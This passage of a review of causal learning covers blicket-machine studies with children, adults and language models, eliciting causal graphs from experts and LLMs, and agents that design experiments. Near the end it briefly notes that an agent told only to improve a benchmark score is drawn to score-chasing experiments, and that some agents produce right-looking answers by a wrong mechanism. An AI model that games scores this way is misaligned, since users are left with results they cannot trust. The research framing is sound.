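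She could test pairs next, but only one of the six would light the machine without extra objects. Testing three at a time is better. A, B and C together would light the machine under four of the 13 remaining hypotheses, while A and B would light it under only one. Testing all three therefore has an expected information gain of 0.89 bits, compared with 0.39 for the pair.

"All" rules are usually slower to find because learners don't know the rule when they start, and most people start with single objects. An "all" rule is no harder in itself than an "any" rule. If the learner had started by putting on every object except one, leaving out A, B, C and D in turn, the number of hypotheses would have fallen from 32 to 11, 6, 2 and 1. Under an "all" rule, leaving out a blicket keeps the light off, just as adding a blicket turns it on under an "any" rule.

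### Children left to explore

In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), Kosoy, Liu and colleagues gave 85 four- and five-year-olds an on-screen machine with three objects, two of them blickets, and let them experiment for as long as they liked. The children had first watched videos of two other machines. About half the children saw videos that made clear that one machine followed an "any" rule and the other an "all" rule. The rest saw videos that fitted many possible rules.

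Of the children who had seen both rules at work, 71% produced enough evidence to identify the blickets, compared with 32% of the others. The children who had seen both rules tried only slightly more of the seven possible combinations, 5.4 on average against 3.8, so knowing what kinds of rule were possible seems to have helped them choose which ones to try. Producing enough evidence didn't guarantee a correct conclusion. Children used the name "blicket" more often for blickets than for other objects, but they made many mistakes.

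On average, children turned the light on within 25 seconds but kept exploring, for about three minutes in total. They explored about as much under either rule. Many repeated tests, and about two thirds put the same objects on the machine in a different order, although order made no difference. An ideal learner who considered only "any" and "all" rules would have needed about four tests.

Kosoy and colleagues think the children were considering more possibilities than that, such as a machine that responds to order or sometimes fails. If so, the extra tests were reasonable. But children who had seen both rules at work tried different orders just as often as those who hadn't, even though they had less reason to. Some may simply have enjoyed testing, like the children in Liquin and Gopnik's study who tried blocks they knew would lose them stickers.

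### Testing for the kind of rule

Some tests are useful mainly for understanding later machines. Suppose a learner knows that A and B are blickets but doesn't know whether the machine's rule is "any" or "all". Testing A alone will show her which rule it is, but not whether C or D is a blicket. The test could save her many tests on similar machines later, but she has little reason to run it if she only wants a list of this machine's blickets.

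In *Actively learning to learn causal relationships*, Jiang and Lucas (2022) looked for this kind of foresight in adults. In their first experiment, 212 people worked on one or two practice machines and then on a new one with nine blocks. In their first test of the new machine, people who had practised on "all" machines put more blocks on it than people who had practised on "any" machines. They had no evidence about the new machine yet, so they must have carried over an expectation about the kind of rule it followed.

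Practising with the right kind of rule also helped people identify the new machine's blickets, but the benefit was clear only when the new machine followed an "any" rule. Jiang and Lucas suspected that nine blocks were too many for an "all" rule. In a second experiment, with 250 people and six blocks, practice did help with "all" rules.

The second experiment also compared computer models of how people choose tests. Six blocks allow 64 combinations, so random guessing gives each a probability of 0.016. These are the average probabilities that the models gave to the combinations people actually chose:

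| Model of the learner | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Tests for both the blickets and the kind of rule, and carries over what it learned in practice | 0.053 |
| The same, but starts afresh on each machine | 0.058 |
| Tests only for the blickets | 0.015 |
| Assumes a single blicket is always enough | 0.018 |

The model that tests only for the blickets matched people's choices no better than guessing, which is good evidence that people also try to find out what kind of rule the machine follows. The evidence that they carry this knowledge to the next machine is weaker, because the model that starts afresh matched slightly better on average. However, the full model was the best match for the largest number of individuals. Perhaps some people carry the knowledge over and others treat an unusual practice machine as an exception.

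### Choosing the tests and seeing the answers

In earlier experiments, adults who watched a fixed series of tests were worse than preschool children at recognising "all" rules. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, asked whether adults would do better if they could choose the tests themselves. They recruited 306 people aged 22 to 35 and gave them a machine with four objects. Two of the objects were blickets, which they called "nexioms" in case anyone had heard of the original task.

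A third of the participants, the explorers, chose their own tests and decided when to stop. Another third, the watchers, each saw the tests and results of one explorer. The remaining third, the proposers, suggested tests of their own but received the results of an explorer's tests instead. Everyone then picked out the nexioms, and chose between an "any" rule and an "all" rule. These are the results for the "all" rule, with 51 people in each group:

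| Group | Identified the right objects | Identified the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 69% | 82% |
| Watchers | 45% | 69% |
| Proposers | 12% | 57% |

Under the "any" rule, scores were generally higher and the groups were in less disagreement, though explorers still did best.

Explorers and watchers had the same evidence, so an ideal reasoner would have scored equally well in either position. Samiei and colleagues' explanation for the gap is that explorers can test the possibilities they have in mind, whereas a watcher may be wondering about object C while the explorer tests A and B. The explorer also stops when she feels sure, which may be too early for the watcher. Some watchers may also have paid less attention. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but letting watchers request a few extra tests at the end would show how much the stopping point matters.

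Proposers learned very little. Guessing between two rules gives 50%, and someone who assumes there are two nexioms and picks a pair at random will be right 17% of the time. Thinking up tests is therefore not enough to produce the explorers' advantage. Samiei and colleagues don't make clear what proposers saw of the results, so it is harder to say why proposers did so much worse than watchers. If proposers could see which objects the explorer had tested, they had the same evidence as the watchers, and planning their own tests must have distracted them from it. If they saw only whether the light came on, they may have attributed the result to the test they had proposed. Their evidence would then have been misleading, and low scores would be expected.

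Samiei and colleagues conclude that adults' trouble with "all" rules comes largely from having to learn from someone else's tests. Their results support this for identifying the objects, but the 13-point gap between explorers and watchers in identifying the rule could be due to chance. Explorers also found the "all" rule harder than the "any" rule. They ran an average of 9.6 tests under the "all" rule and 6.4 under the "any" rule, and the number who got both the objects and the rule right was 34 of 51 under "all" and 48 of 51 under "any".

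### Language models at the machine

Early language models did badly at blicket problems. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) tested Google's LaMDA on a series of tasks from child psychology. Its lowest scores were in causal reasoning, and it could make little use of the evidence about a blicket machine.

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the task into a text game in which models choose their own tests. The model adds or removes one object at a time, for up to 32 steps, and then classifies each object as a blicket or not. The models included GPT-4o (August 2024 version), and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as they were in March 2025. All did worse with eight objects than with four, and generally did worse under the "all" rule. A program that always chose the step with the highest expected information gain solved every game and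 needed about as many steps under either rule, so the models' difficulty with "all" rules came from how they played.

The models' choice of tests was part of the problem. With eight objects, some models, including DeepSeek-R1, at times ruled out hypotheses more slowly than a program that moved objects at random. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models the ideal program's test results instead, the models' answers under the "all" rule improved, but only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score. GPT-4o still did worse under the "all" rule than under the "any" rule, so it also had trouble interpreting good evidence.

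The researchers also gave the models a written version of an experiment that psychologists had run with adults and four-year-olds. The learner first sees a machine that lights up only for a certain pair of objects, which suggests an "all" rule. The learner then sees three new objects tested on the same machine. A and B each fail alone, A and C together light it up, and nobody tries C alone. Under an "any" rule, C is the only blicket, but under an "all" rule, A is one too. Four-year-olds tend to conclude that A is a blicket, while adults tend not to, and most of the models answered like adults. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models picked up this preference from text written by adults. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the answers are similar.

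Their remedy is to make the model write down its hypotheses:

1. Ask the model for many possible explanations, each giving a set of blickets and a rule. Discard duplicates and treat the rest as equally likely.
2. Ask it for the action that would rule out as many of them as possible.
3. Cross out the explanations that the result contradicts, and repeat.

Without a list of hypotheses, a model may treat "any" rules as far more likely than "all" rules. A list gives equal weight to every hypothesis on it, including those the model would consider unlikely. With eight objects, longer initial lists led to better tests and better answers, and the gap between the two rules disappeared. The list has to be fairly long because eight objects allow 512 hypotheses, and the model can't confirm one that isn't on the list.

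Jhaveri and colleagues found that their prompt to test opposites also helps on blicket machines. It raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 86% with thinking, but lowered it from 64% to 56% without thinking.

Samiei and colleagues tested six newer or updated models on the machine they had given to people. These are the numbers of games in which each model got both the objects and the rule right:

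| Model | Released | "All" rule, out of 24 | "Any" rule, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 22 | 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 15 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 10 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | Version varies | 8 | 24 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 6 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-chat | Version varies | 1 | 11 |

DeepSeek uses the same two names for whichever versions it currently offers, so we can't date the models from the names alone. The 24 games were six set-ups played four times each, so they are weaker evidence than games with 24 different set-ups.

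Every model did better under the "any" rule than the "all" rule, but the difference was small for GPT-5. It solved 92% of the "all" games, compared with 67% for the human explorers, and its successful games took slightly fewer tests than theirs (10.4 against 11.2). Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally remain below the top human performers, but they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. The top performers did use fewer tests than GPT-5, averaging 8.5.

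### When the rule changes

By April 2026, the ordinary task was too easy for some models. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, solved every game with a fixed "any" or "all" rule. The instructions in that study described both rules in advance, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues' mentioned only a hidden rule. Some of the improvement since GPT-4o may come from this difference, much as children chose better tests after seeing both rules at work.

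Alderete and colleagues made the task harder by changing the rule partway through. In the hardest version, there are five objects, and the machine at first needs A and B together to light up. After it has lit up a few times, it silently switches to needing C, D and E together. This is also an "all" rule, but the instructions never mentioned that the rule could change. The model has to detect that its explanation no longer works and restart its search.

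They compared three versions of the agent, all using Sonnet 4.5. The first had only the task description. The second also had a plan with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, review the evidence, and verify the answer. The third had the plan and a monitor, a smaller model that looked for signs that the agent was considering the wrong kinds of explanation. If a rule had worked several times and then failed, for example, the monitor could tell the agent that the rule seemed to have changed, and add a stage to the plan for investigating this. Each version played 50 games:

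| Version | Correct, all games | Stopped right at the switch | Correct, among games that continued after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 70% | 14% | 73.3% |
| With plan | 68% | 28% | 93.9% |
| With plan and monitor | 90% | 6% | 95.3% |

The plan helped the agent find the new rule. Without it, every mistake the agent made after the switch was to name all five objects as blickets. With it, the agent tested combinations more systematically, but its overall score didn't improve because it also ran into the switch more often and then tended to stop. An agent that stops there gives the old rule, which is wrong even though it fits everything the agent has seen.

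The monitor mainly kept the agent from stopping at that moment. It is unclear how, because an agent that has just triggered the switch may not yet have seen the old rule fail. Any message that encouraged more testing might have had some of the same effect, and a comparison with a neutral message would show how much. The evidence for the plan is also fairly weak, because it comes from about 30 games per version, and Alderete and colleagues adopted the measure in the last column only after earlier runs had shown that stopping at the switch was a problem.

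Neither addition reliably helped with two other kinds of machine. One needed a particular pair of objects, and even with the right pair it lit up only 70% of the time. All three versions of the agent solved between 73% and 77% of these games. The monitor detected the unreliability in 77% of them, but this didn't lead to better answers. Repeating tests would be the natural response, since the right pair fails three times in a row less than 3% of the time. The other machine needed the objects in a particular order. The agent solved 20% of those games with the task description alone and 30% with the plan and monitor, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The four- and five-year-olds in Kosoy and colleagues' study repeated tests and varied the order without anyone suggesting it, though their machine was simpler.

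The designers had also written the monitor's ideas in advance, including that the rule might change, that order might matter and that the machine might be unreliable. Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that the agent chose from their list and did not come up with new kinds of rule. They propose giving an agent with a memory a series of machines, each with new objects, to see whether it learns to expect rule changes. Jiang and Lucas's participants did something similar when they began a new machine by testing several blocks at once.

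## Asking an expert or a language model what causes what

Some learners can't experiment. A doctor who studies heart defects in newborn babies can read their records but can't assign the defects, and observational data rarely determine the direction of every arrow in a causal graph. She can ask an expert or a language model and use the answers to complete the graph. The resulting graph depends partly on how she words her questions.

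### One pair at a time

The simplest method is to ask, for every pair of variables, whether one causes the other. Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Order*, show that this can give a wrong graph even when every answer is right. Suppose smoking damages the lungs, the damage leads to respiratory disease, and there is no other route. An expert who doesn't know that lung damage is one of the variables will correctly say that smoking causes respiratory disease. The learner then draws an arrow from smoking to disease, which wrongly implies that smoking would cause disease even if it left the lungs unharmed. For a chain of five variables, a perfect expert's answers would produce ten arrows instead of four.

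Separate answers can also contradict one another. Someone might say that exercise improves sleep, that sleep improves mood, and that a good mood makes people exercise. Together, these answers form a cycle. All three may be true over several weeks, but most methods for learning graphs assume there is no feedback, so they can't use a cycle.

Mistakes create cycles too. Suppose A affects B and both affect C, and an expert judges each pair correctly 80% of the time, reverses it 10% of the time and sees no effect 10% of the time. Her three answers will form a cycle about 7% of the time. Twenty variables form 1,140 trios, so a large graph will probably have several cycles.

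### Three at a time

Vashishtha and colleagues' remedy has five steps:

1. Ask about every set of three variables, and tell the expert to draw the arrows among them without making a cycle.
2. For each pair, take a vote among all the trios that contain it. With 20 variables, each pair gets 18 votes.
3. If there is a tie, ask a more expensive expert.
4. If cycles remain, drop the links on which the votes were most divided.
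5. Keep only the order of the variables, from causes to effects.

The third variable can help the expert notice that an effect is indirect, but only if it is the right variable. This matters less after the last step, because the order "smoking, lung damage, disease" is correct with or without the extra arrow. If there are no hidden common causes, the order is also enough to estimate the effect of a treatment. The learner adjusts for every variable that comes before the treatment, as Cheryl did for potassium. But the order doesn't show which effects are direct.

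Vashishtha and colleagues also argue that forbidding cycles within a trio makes each answer more accurate. Their proof appears to leave some cases out of its final sum. With those included, an expert's error rate of 20% would rise to about 21%, because a mistake about one pair can rule out the right answer about another. Any benefit must therefore come from the added context and the votes.

They tested two OpenAI models from 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, on networks that experts had drawn up. A wrong arrow is one that is missing, superfluous or reversed, and an order error is a true arrow that runs against the learner's order. These are the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo:

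| Network (variables) | Cycles, pairs | Wrong arrows, pairs | Wrong arrows, triplets | Order errors, pairs | Order errors, triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer (5) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Earthquake (5) | 0 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Survey (6) | 0 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Asia, modified (7) | 7 | 15 | 11 | No order | 1 |
| Alzheimer's (11) | 684 | 42 | 28 | No order | 4 |
| Covid-19 (11) | Over 1,000 | 41 | 30 | No order | 0 |
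| Child (20) | Over 3,000 | 177 | 28 | No order | 1 |
| Neuropathic pain (22) | Over 5,000 | 212 | 24 | No order | 3 |

The Child network, which describes heart disease in babies, has 25 arrows. Using a stronger model didn't solve the problem with asking about pairs, since GPT-4 produced 148 wrong arrows and more than 10,000 cycles. Asking about triplets seems to work far better, but the 28 errors in the table are more than the 25 that a graph with no arrows would have, one for each missing arrow.

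Most of the improvement on Child came from step 4. Before that step, the triplet graph had 138 wrong arrows and 391 cycles. A better pairwise prompt, with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, also gave 138 wrong arrows, but more than 500 cycles. The votes helped mainly by showing which links to drop, and dropping them left 10 of the 20 variables without links. GPT-4 with triplets left 6 variables without links and had 24 wrong arrows.

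The triplet order is more impressive, because it contradicted only one of Child's 25 arrows, while a random order would contradict about half. However, an order that leaves out unlinked variables has fewer chances to be wrong. Two much smaller models, Phi-3 and Llama 3 8B, made 17 and 12 order errors on Child, no better than chance.

Asking about triplets instead of pairs also helped people. Fifteen annotators with some scientific training worked on four of the small networks. Their answers about pairs produced cycles in two of the networks, but their answers about triplets produced none. However, the researchers used the true graph to break ties in the triplet votes, which makes the method look better than it would in practice.

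### Newer models

Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, asked three small language models from 2025 (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini) for whole graphs of 26 networks with 8 to 70 variables, with a confidence for each arrow. They combined the models' answers and also ran three standard algorithms on 10,000 simulated cases from each network. The language models found 60% of the true links and the algorithms found 80%. But among the links they found, the language models got the direction right 96% of the time, compared with 77% for the algorithms. A simple average of the two sources beat the better one on 22 of the 26 networks.

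Only 7% of the language models' false arrows were true arrows reversed. Another 31% were indirect effects, and 30% joined two variables with a common cause. These models were given every variable in the network, so the confusion between direct and indirect effects doesn't come only from asking about variables in pairs.

In *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors*, Lyu, Turcan and colleagues (2025) use data to find the links and ask a language model only about their directions. The model tended to choose whichever direction the question listed first and never chose "I don't know", so they ask five times in each order and keep an answer only if the majority is the same both ways. About 5% of the directions they kept were wrong, compared with 27% for the usual way of finding the first directions from data. Results with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were similar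 to those with smaller models. Neither study compares pairs with triplets on newer models, so it is unclear whether stronger models still produce so many cycles.

### Choosing the next question

Experts' time is limited, so it helps to ask the most informative questions first. Take the three equivalent graphs from the first section (the chain A → B → C, the fork and the reversed chain), each with a probability of one third. With a perfect expert, expected information gain works for questions just as it does for interventions:

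| Question | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| Is there a direct link between A and C, and which way does it run? | 0 |
| Is there a direct link between A and B, and which way does it run? | 0.918 |
| Does A affect C, or C affect A, directly or indirectly? | 1.585 |

None of the graphs has a direct link between A and C, so asking about one doesn't distinguish them. Asking which of the two affects the other, if either, even indirectly, does distinguish them, because A affects C in the chain, C affects A in the reversed chain, and neither affects the other in the fork. A question that includes indirect effects is therefore useful, as long as the learner doesn't take the answer to mean there is a direct link.

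*Iterative Causal Discovery* (Uehara, 2026) starts with the data and gives each possible link a certificate. If the data settle the link, the certificate gives the theorem that justifies its direction or marks the link as indirect. Otherwise, it gives the reason the data can't settle the link, such as a linear relationship with bell-curve noise, and what to ask an expert. The method asks the expert only about these unsettled links. A certificate can be wrong if its assumptions don't hold. On real measurements of 11 proteins, about a third of the directions the method took from the data were wrong, even after a cross-check.

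Uehara also proves that if K variables each affect at least one other, 1 + K questions are enough. One question is used to identify those K variables, and one more for each of them to list its direct effects. On Alarm, a network with 37 variables and 46 arrows, that is 27 questions, whereas asking about each pair separately would take 666. The theorem does not rule out that fewer than 1 + K questions could be enough, although the paper's title calls this a lower bound.

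The bound also makes the task sound easier than it is, because each answer is a list chosen from up to 36 variables. Together the lists contain the whole graph, so a learner with such an expert needs no data. On the protein network, asking for lists took 8 questions, while a version that used the data and first asked about some single links took 13. The expert in these tests was a program that looked up the true graph. Certificates are more useful when a real expert can answer questions about particular links but can't list all of a variable's effects.

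*Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) describes a learner that allows for the expert's mistakes. It starts with many candidate graphs, weighted by how well they fit the data. For each pair of variables, it predicts how likely the expert is to say that one directly affects the other, that the effect runs the other way, or that there is no direct link. It then asks the question with the highest expected information gain and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time and gives each wrong answer 10% of the time. Asking her about A and B in the trio gains an expected 0.40 bits, compared with 0.918 from an expert who is always right. If she says that A affects B, the probability of the chain rises from 33% to 80%.

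If she repeats her answer, the rule raises the probability to 97%. This is justified only if her second answer is independent of her first, but a person or model that has learned a false claim will probably repeat it. Votes among triplets from one model have the same weakness. Bonilla and colleagues prove that their method finds the true graph, as far as data and answers can determine it, if the right answer is always the most likely one and the learner can ask about each unclear pair without limit. They acknowledge that real experts' errors may be correlated.

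In their tests, 40 questions removed about 14 wrong arrows from a graph of the same 11 proteins, though 40 is a lot for a network with only 55 pairs. On 50 genes from the K562 screen described earlier, the method clearly beat simpler ways of choosing questions after about 100 of them. It also did at least about as well as those alternatives when the experts were unusually noisy or favoured one direction. All the experts were simulated, and none was designed to mislead the learner.

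### Answers that follow the names

An expert's answer may describe what people generally believe about two variables instead of how the variables behave in the system under study. In the pancreatic cancer experiment, for example, blocking IKK affected CXCL9 differently in the two cell lines. If a learner asks only whether IKK affects CXCL9, the answer will probably reflect whichever cells the published studies used. More votes or a better choice of pairs won't correct this bias.

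Lyu and colleagues measured how much language models rely on variable names by replacing them with the names of animals, colours or atoms. The scores below are for GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. The scale runs from 0 for a graph with no correct arrows to 1 for a perfect graph.

| Method | Asia | Insurance | Hepar2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues' method | 0.93 → 0.67 | 0.87 → 0.65 | 0.72 → 0.36 |
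| Causal Order | 0.93 → 0.54 | 0.77 → 0.30 | 0.70 → 0.25 |
| Asking for the whole graph | 0.71 → 0.22 | 0.27 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.05 |
| Best method with data alone | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.37 |

Nobody could tell from the names alone whether "tiger" causes "blue", so some fall in performance was inevitable. A careful expert would decline to answer, and the learner would then do as well as with data alone. Lyu and colleagues' method came close to this level because it discards inconsistent answers. Causal Order did much worse than data alone, which suggests that the model's guesses overrode useful evidence.

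The test doesn't show whether the model understands medicine or has memorised these graphs, which researchers have used for decades. Evidence of memorisation is mixed. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports strong signs that a model had memorised popular networks. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), GPT-5-nano reproduced the Asia network almost perfectly but showed little or no memorisation of the other networks tested. *DMCD* (2026) reports no evidence that memorisation explained its results, and attributes them to the meaning of the names and descriptions.

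Kitson and Constantinou disguised the variables' names but kept their meaning, so that "asia" became "endemic_travel". Networks that were easier to recognise didn't benefit more from the language models' answers. But another language model wrote the new names and descriptions after seeing the true graph, so they could contain hints about that graph.

Newer graphs are a better test. On four that Lyu and colleagues describe as newer than GPT-4o-mini's training data, their method scored 0.39 to 0.73, compared with 0.25 to 0.53 for data alone. But two of the four seem to be the Alzheimer's and Covid-19 graphs that Vashishtha and colleagues date to 2023 and 2022, so they may have been in the training data.

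### Useful priors or repeated claims

A language model can be useful even when it only repeats known claims. Passive data often can't show whether smoking causes cancer or cancer causes smoking, but any medical textbook gives the answer, and a model can repeat it. The high accuracy on causal direction in Kitson and Constantinou's study supports using a model this way. The model's answers are less reliable on whether a link is direct, but data can often help settle that question.

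But these tests are little evidence of whether the claims are true. Kitson and Constantinou chose networks whose structure came from experts or from reviews of published research, then simulated data from them. A model that repeats the literature will do well on such a test even where the literature is wrong. The answers may help much less on subjects where less is published. On a network of 283 genes, Causal Order scored 0.05, data alone 0.06 and Lyu and colleagues' method 0.18. Vashishtha and colleagues don't expect language models to be useful for completely new variables and relationships.

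It therefore makes sense to treat the answers as evidence that data can outweigh, and to record which arrows depend on them. If the learner fixes an arrow because a model gave a confident answer, no later data can correct it. A stricter test of context bias would use familiar names in a simulated system where some of the usual effects are missing or reversed. If a method still produced the textbook graph despite plenty of contradicting data, its users would learn nothing about how their own system is unusual.

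## AI agents that plan their own experiments

A language model that can run experiments is an agent that might discover something new about a subject, rather than only repeat what people have already written. To test this ability, researchers simulate a system with a known causal graph, hide the graph from the agent, and let it make a limited number of observations and interventions.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent in a simulation that resembles a company's online experiments. The agent has to say which variables directly affect an outcome Y, and by how much. The variables have random strings for names, so textbook knowledge doesn't help. The agent can observe a sample of cases or, at a higher price per case, run an experiment. To run one, it picks some variables and two lists of values for them, and the program applies one list to a random half of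 the sample and the other list to the rest.

### Holding the other variables fixed

A controlled experiment here changes one candidate cause and holds the others fixed. Suppose each unit of A raises B by 2, each unit of B raises Y by 3, and A has no direct effect on Y. If the agent raises A by 1 and lets B change, Y rises by 6, and A looks like a direct cause. If the agent holds B fixed, Y doesn't change. An uncontrolled experiment can also hide a direct cause. If each unit of A also directly lowered Y by 6, the two effects would cancel, and Y would respond to A only when the agent held B fixed.

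Both experiments are properly randomised. The uncontrolled one correctly measures A's total effect, and the mistake is to report that as a direct effect.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made little use of controlled experiments. It ran none when Liu and colleagues showed it the true graphs of 15 simulated systems and asked only for effect sizes. When they gave it results from a controlled experiment on each candidate cause, it named exactly the right direct causes in 14 of 15 systems. That fell to 9 of 15 when they gave it results from uncontrolled experiments, although it could have obtained the missing data. These samples are small, but they suggest that the model is better at interpreting good evidence than at collecting it.

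A much larger budget made the agent more successful without much changing the kind of experiment it ran:

| | Default budget | 125 times the default |
|---|---|---|
| Named exactly the right direct causes | 17% | 78% |
| Episodes with a controlled experiment | 0% | 15% |
| Share of errors on candidates it never tested | 90% | 0% |
| Share of errors on candidates it tested without holding the others fixed | 6% | 81% |

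The agent also ran no controlled experiments at the intermediate budgets. The error shares at the largest budget come from only 16 errors, but the agent clearly spent the extra money on testing more candidates.

The default budget was already generous. Liu and colleagues also wrote a simple fixed procedure that screens the variables, runs one controlled experiment on each, and applies a standard significance test. It got exactly the right answer in 299 of 300 trials at the default budget and in 60 of 300 at a fifth of that budget.

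The main difficulty depends on the system. In graphs where some causes act through others, 44% of errors came from uncontrolled experiments, compared with 1% in graphs without such indirect effects. Larger graphs mostly led Sonnet 4.6 to leave more candidates unsettled, with an average of 8.5 for 18 variables compared with 4.6 for six.

Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors across all 13 models to how the agents gathered evidence and the rest to how they interpreted it. Their scoring rules explain part of this figure. They assign each error to the earliest step at which the agent fell short, so an agent that never tested a candidate can't also be faulted for misreading the test. They also count a candidate as untested if the agent judged it from passive data alone.

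### Right answers without a controlled experiment

An agent in this simulation can observe every common cause, so it can find direct causes by running regression on passive data, without a controlled experiment. Regression estimates each variable's effect while statistically holding the others constant. Liu and colleagues gave the agent four basic statistical functions. It then did better at the default budget than it had without them at 125 times that budget, though it still ran hardly any controlled experiments.

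The same analysis would fail if there were a hidden confounder, such as Cheryl's potassium deficiency before she had it measured. An agent that relies on passive data may therefore do well in the simulation but recommend a useless treatment in a hospital. Some of the correct answers also depended heavily on luck. In a comparison of six models, the two weakest used experiments to settle only 2% and 5% of the candidates, yet named exactly the right causes in 13% and 33% of systems. A user who sees only the final answer can't tell how the agent reached it.

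Accurate predictions can also come from a poor causal model. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents study records of crystals, experiment on one crystal, and then predict the frequency of another that obeyed the same equations. The results below are for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort on six-variable systems. The graph score runs from 0 to 1 and measures both how many of the arrows an agent drew are correct and how many of the true arrows it found.

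| Evidence | Correct predictions | Graph score |
|---|---|---|
| Passive records only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Passive records and interventions | 80% | 0.80 |

Someone who judged the agent by its predictions would choose the version with the worse graph, which would probably mislead them when they tried to change a crystal's frequency.

Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini the results of well-chosen interventions instead of letting it choose its own. In systems of four variables, the share of its predictions that were correct rose from 48% to 90%, but its causal graphs got worse. The researchers conclude that good intervention data cannot replace choosing the interventions. Similarly, the adults at the blicket machine learned less from watching someone else's tests, but unlike GPT-5-mini, they did worse on every measure.

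*Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* reports the same problem in a particle physics simulation, where coding agents tried to rediscover a known way to tell particles apart. In 4 of 20 runs with the main model, and 4 of 8 runs with two other models, the agents' results looked right, but the reasoning behind them failed when conditions changed.

### Counting wasted interventions

Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, ask for the whole graph and also score how economically the agent intervenes. For each system, they work out the smallest set of single-variable interventions that would settle every direction left open by passive data. The efficiency score is

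efficiency = smallest sufficient number / the larger of that number and the number used

One intervention on B is enough to tell the three equivalent graphs on A, B and C apart. An agent that makes one intervention scores 100%, and an agent that makes two scores 50%. An agent that makes none also scores 100%, so the score means little unless the agent's graph is also accurate.

They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 48 systems of four to seven variables, with 15 to 50 passive observations each. The budget was the smallest sufficient number of interventions plus at most two. For comparison, they used PC, a classical algorithm that infers links from independences, and added a simple rule: intervene on the variable with the most undirected links. The overall score in this table combines the next two columns:

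| Method | Overall score | Drawn arrows that were right | True arrows found | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with interventions | 42.7% | 66.9% | 32.8% | 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7% | 35.0% | 29.6% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 36.3% | 19.3% | 92.7% |
| Random graphs | 23.6% | 35.0% | 25.0% | – |

The random graphs do fairly well because the true graphs have many arrows. In the smallest systems, for instance, five of the six pairs of variables are linked. PC found only slightly more of the true arrows than Sonnet 4.6 did, but drew far fewer wrong ones.

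Interventions did not clearly help Sonnet 4.6, which had scored 36.1% from passive data alone. With statistical functions, both models reached 100% efficiency, mainly because they rarely intervened, but their overall scores fell to 28.0% and 18.8%. Liu and colleagues may have found the opposite because their agents could collect as many observations as the budget allowed, and each observation used little of it. Even a correct statistical analysis of 15 to 50 cases is often inconclusive.

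The comparison favours PC in some ways, because the systems had no hidden causes and their linear equations and bell-curve noise suited PC's statistical tests. Even so, Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than PC at the two difficulty levels with the least data (36.9% against 30.7%, and 31.9% against 15.2%), though each level had only eight systems. Both language models are older than the best ones in Liu and colleagues' study.

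### Choosing between listed explanations

How an agent should pick its next experiment is easier to study when someone has already listed the possible explanations. Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, considers an agent that wants to know why a machine learning model's score improved. Perhaps the model learned the intended pattern, or perhaps it found a shortcut. Guo's rule chooses the experiment on which the explanations' predictions vary most:

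V(e) = Σₕ p(h) · (m(h, e) − μ(e))²

Here, p(h) is the current probability of explanation h, m(h, e) is the result it predicts for experiment e, and μ(e) is the average prediction, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose three explanations have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and predict results of 0.15, 0.75 and 0.40. Then μ is 0.38 and V is 0.068, and about 80% of V comes from the disagreement between the two most probable explanations. When predictions differ only slightly and the noise is the same everywhere, this rule ranks experiments in the same order as expected information gain but takes much less computation.

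Guo compared four selection rules in simulations with five explanations, ten possible experiments and a budget of four. One of them, "test the favourite", picks the experiment where the likeliest explanation differs most from the average of its rivals. The table shows how often each rule identified the true explanation:

| Predictions given to the learner | Random | Test the favourite | Information gain | Guo's rule |
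|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 95.9% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderately wrong | 75.3% | 91.1% | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| Very wrong | 50.3% | 63.8% | 64.6% | 65.4% |

When prediction errors were moderate, concentrating on the favourite reduced performance by about three percentage points. When they were large, even the best rules were wrong a third of the time, so the quality of the predictions mattered more than the choice between sensible rules.

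In a further test, choosing experiments to get a high score did worse than choosing at random. Guo had planted hidden shortcuts in models that recognise handwritten digits. After one experiment, a learner that chose the experiment with the highest expected accuracy had identified the true explanation 62% of the time, compared with 83% for random choice, 89% for Guo's rule and 93% for information gain. An agent told only to improve a benchmark score has a strong incentive to choose experiments the same way.

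All of these learners had the true explanation on their list, and Guo acknowledges that the method can't recover if the true explanation is missing. If every explanation on the list predicts the same result, V is zero, however surprising the real result would be.

### A peak that no hypothesis predicts

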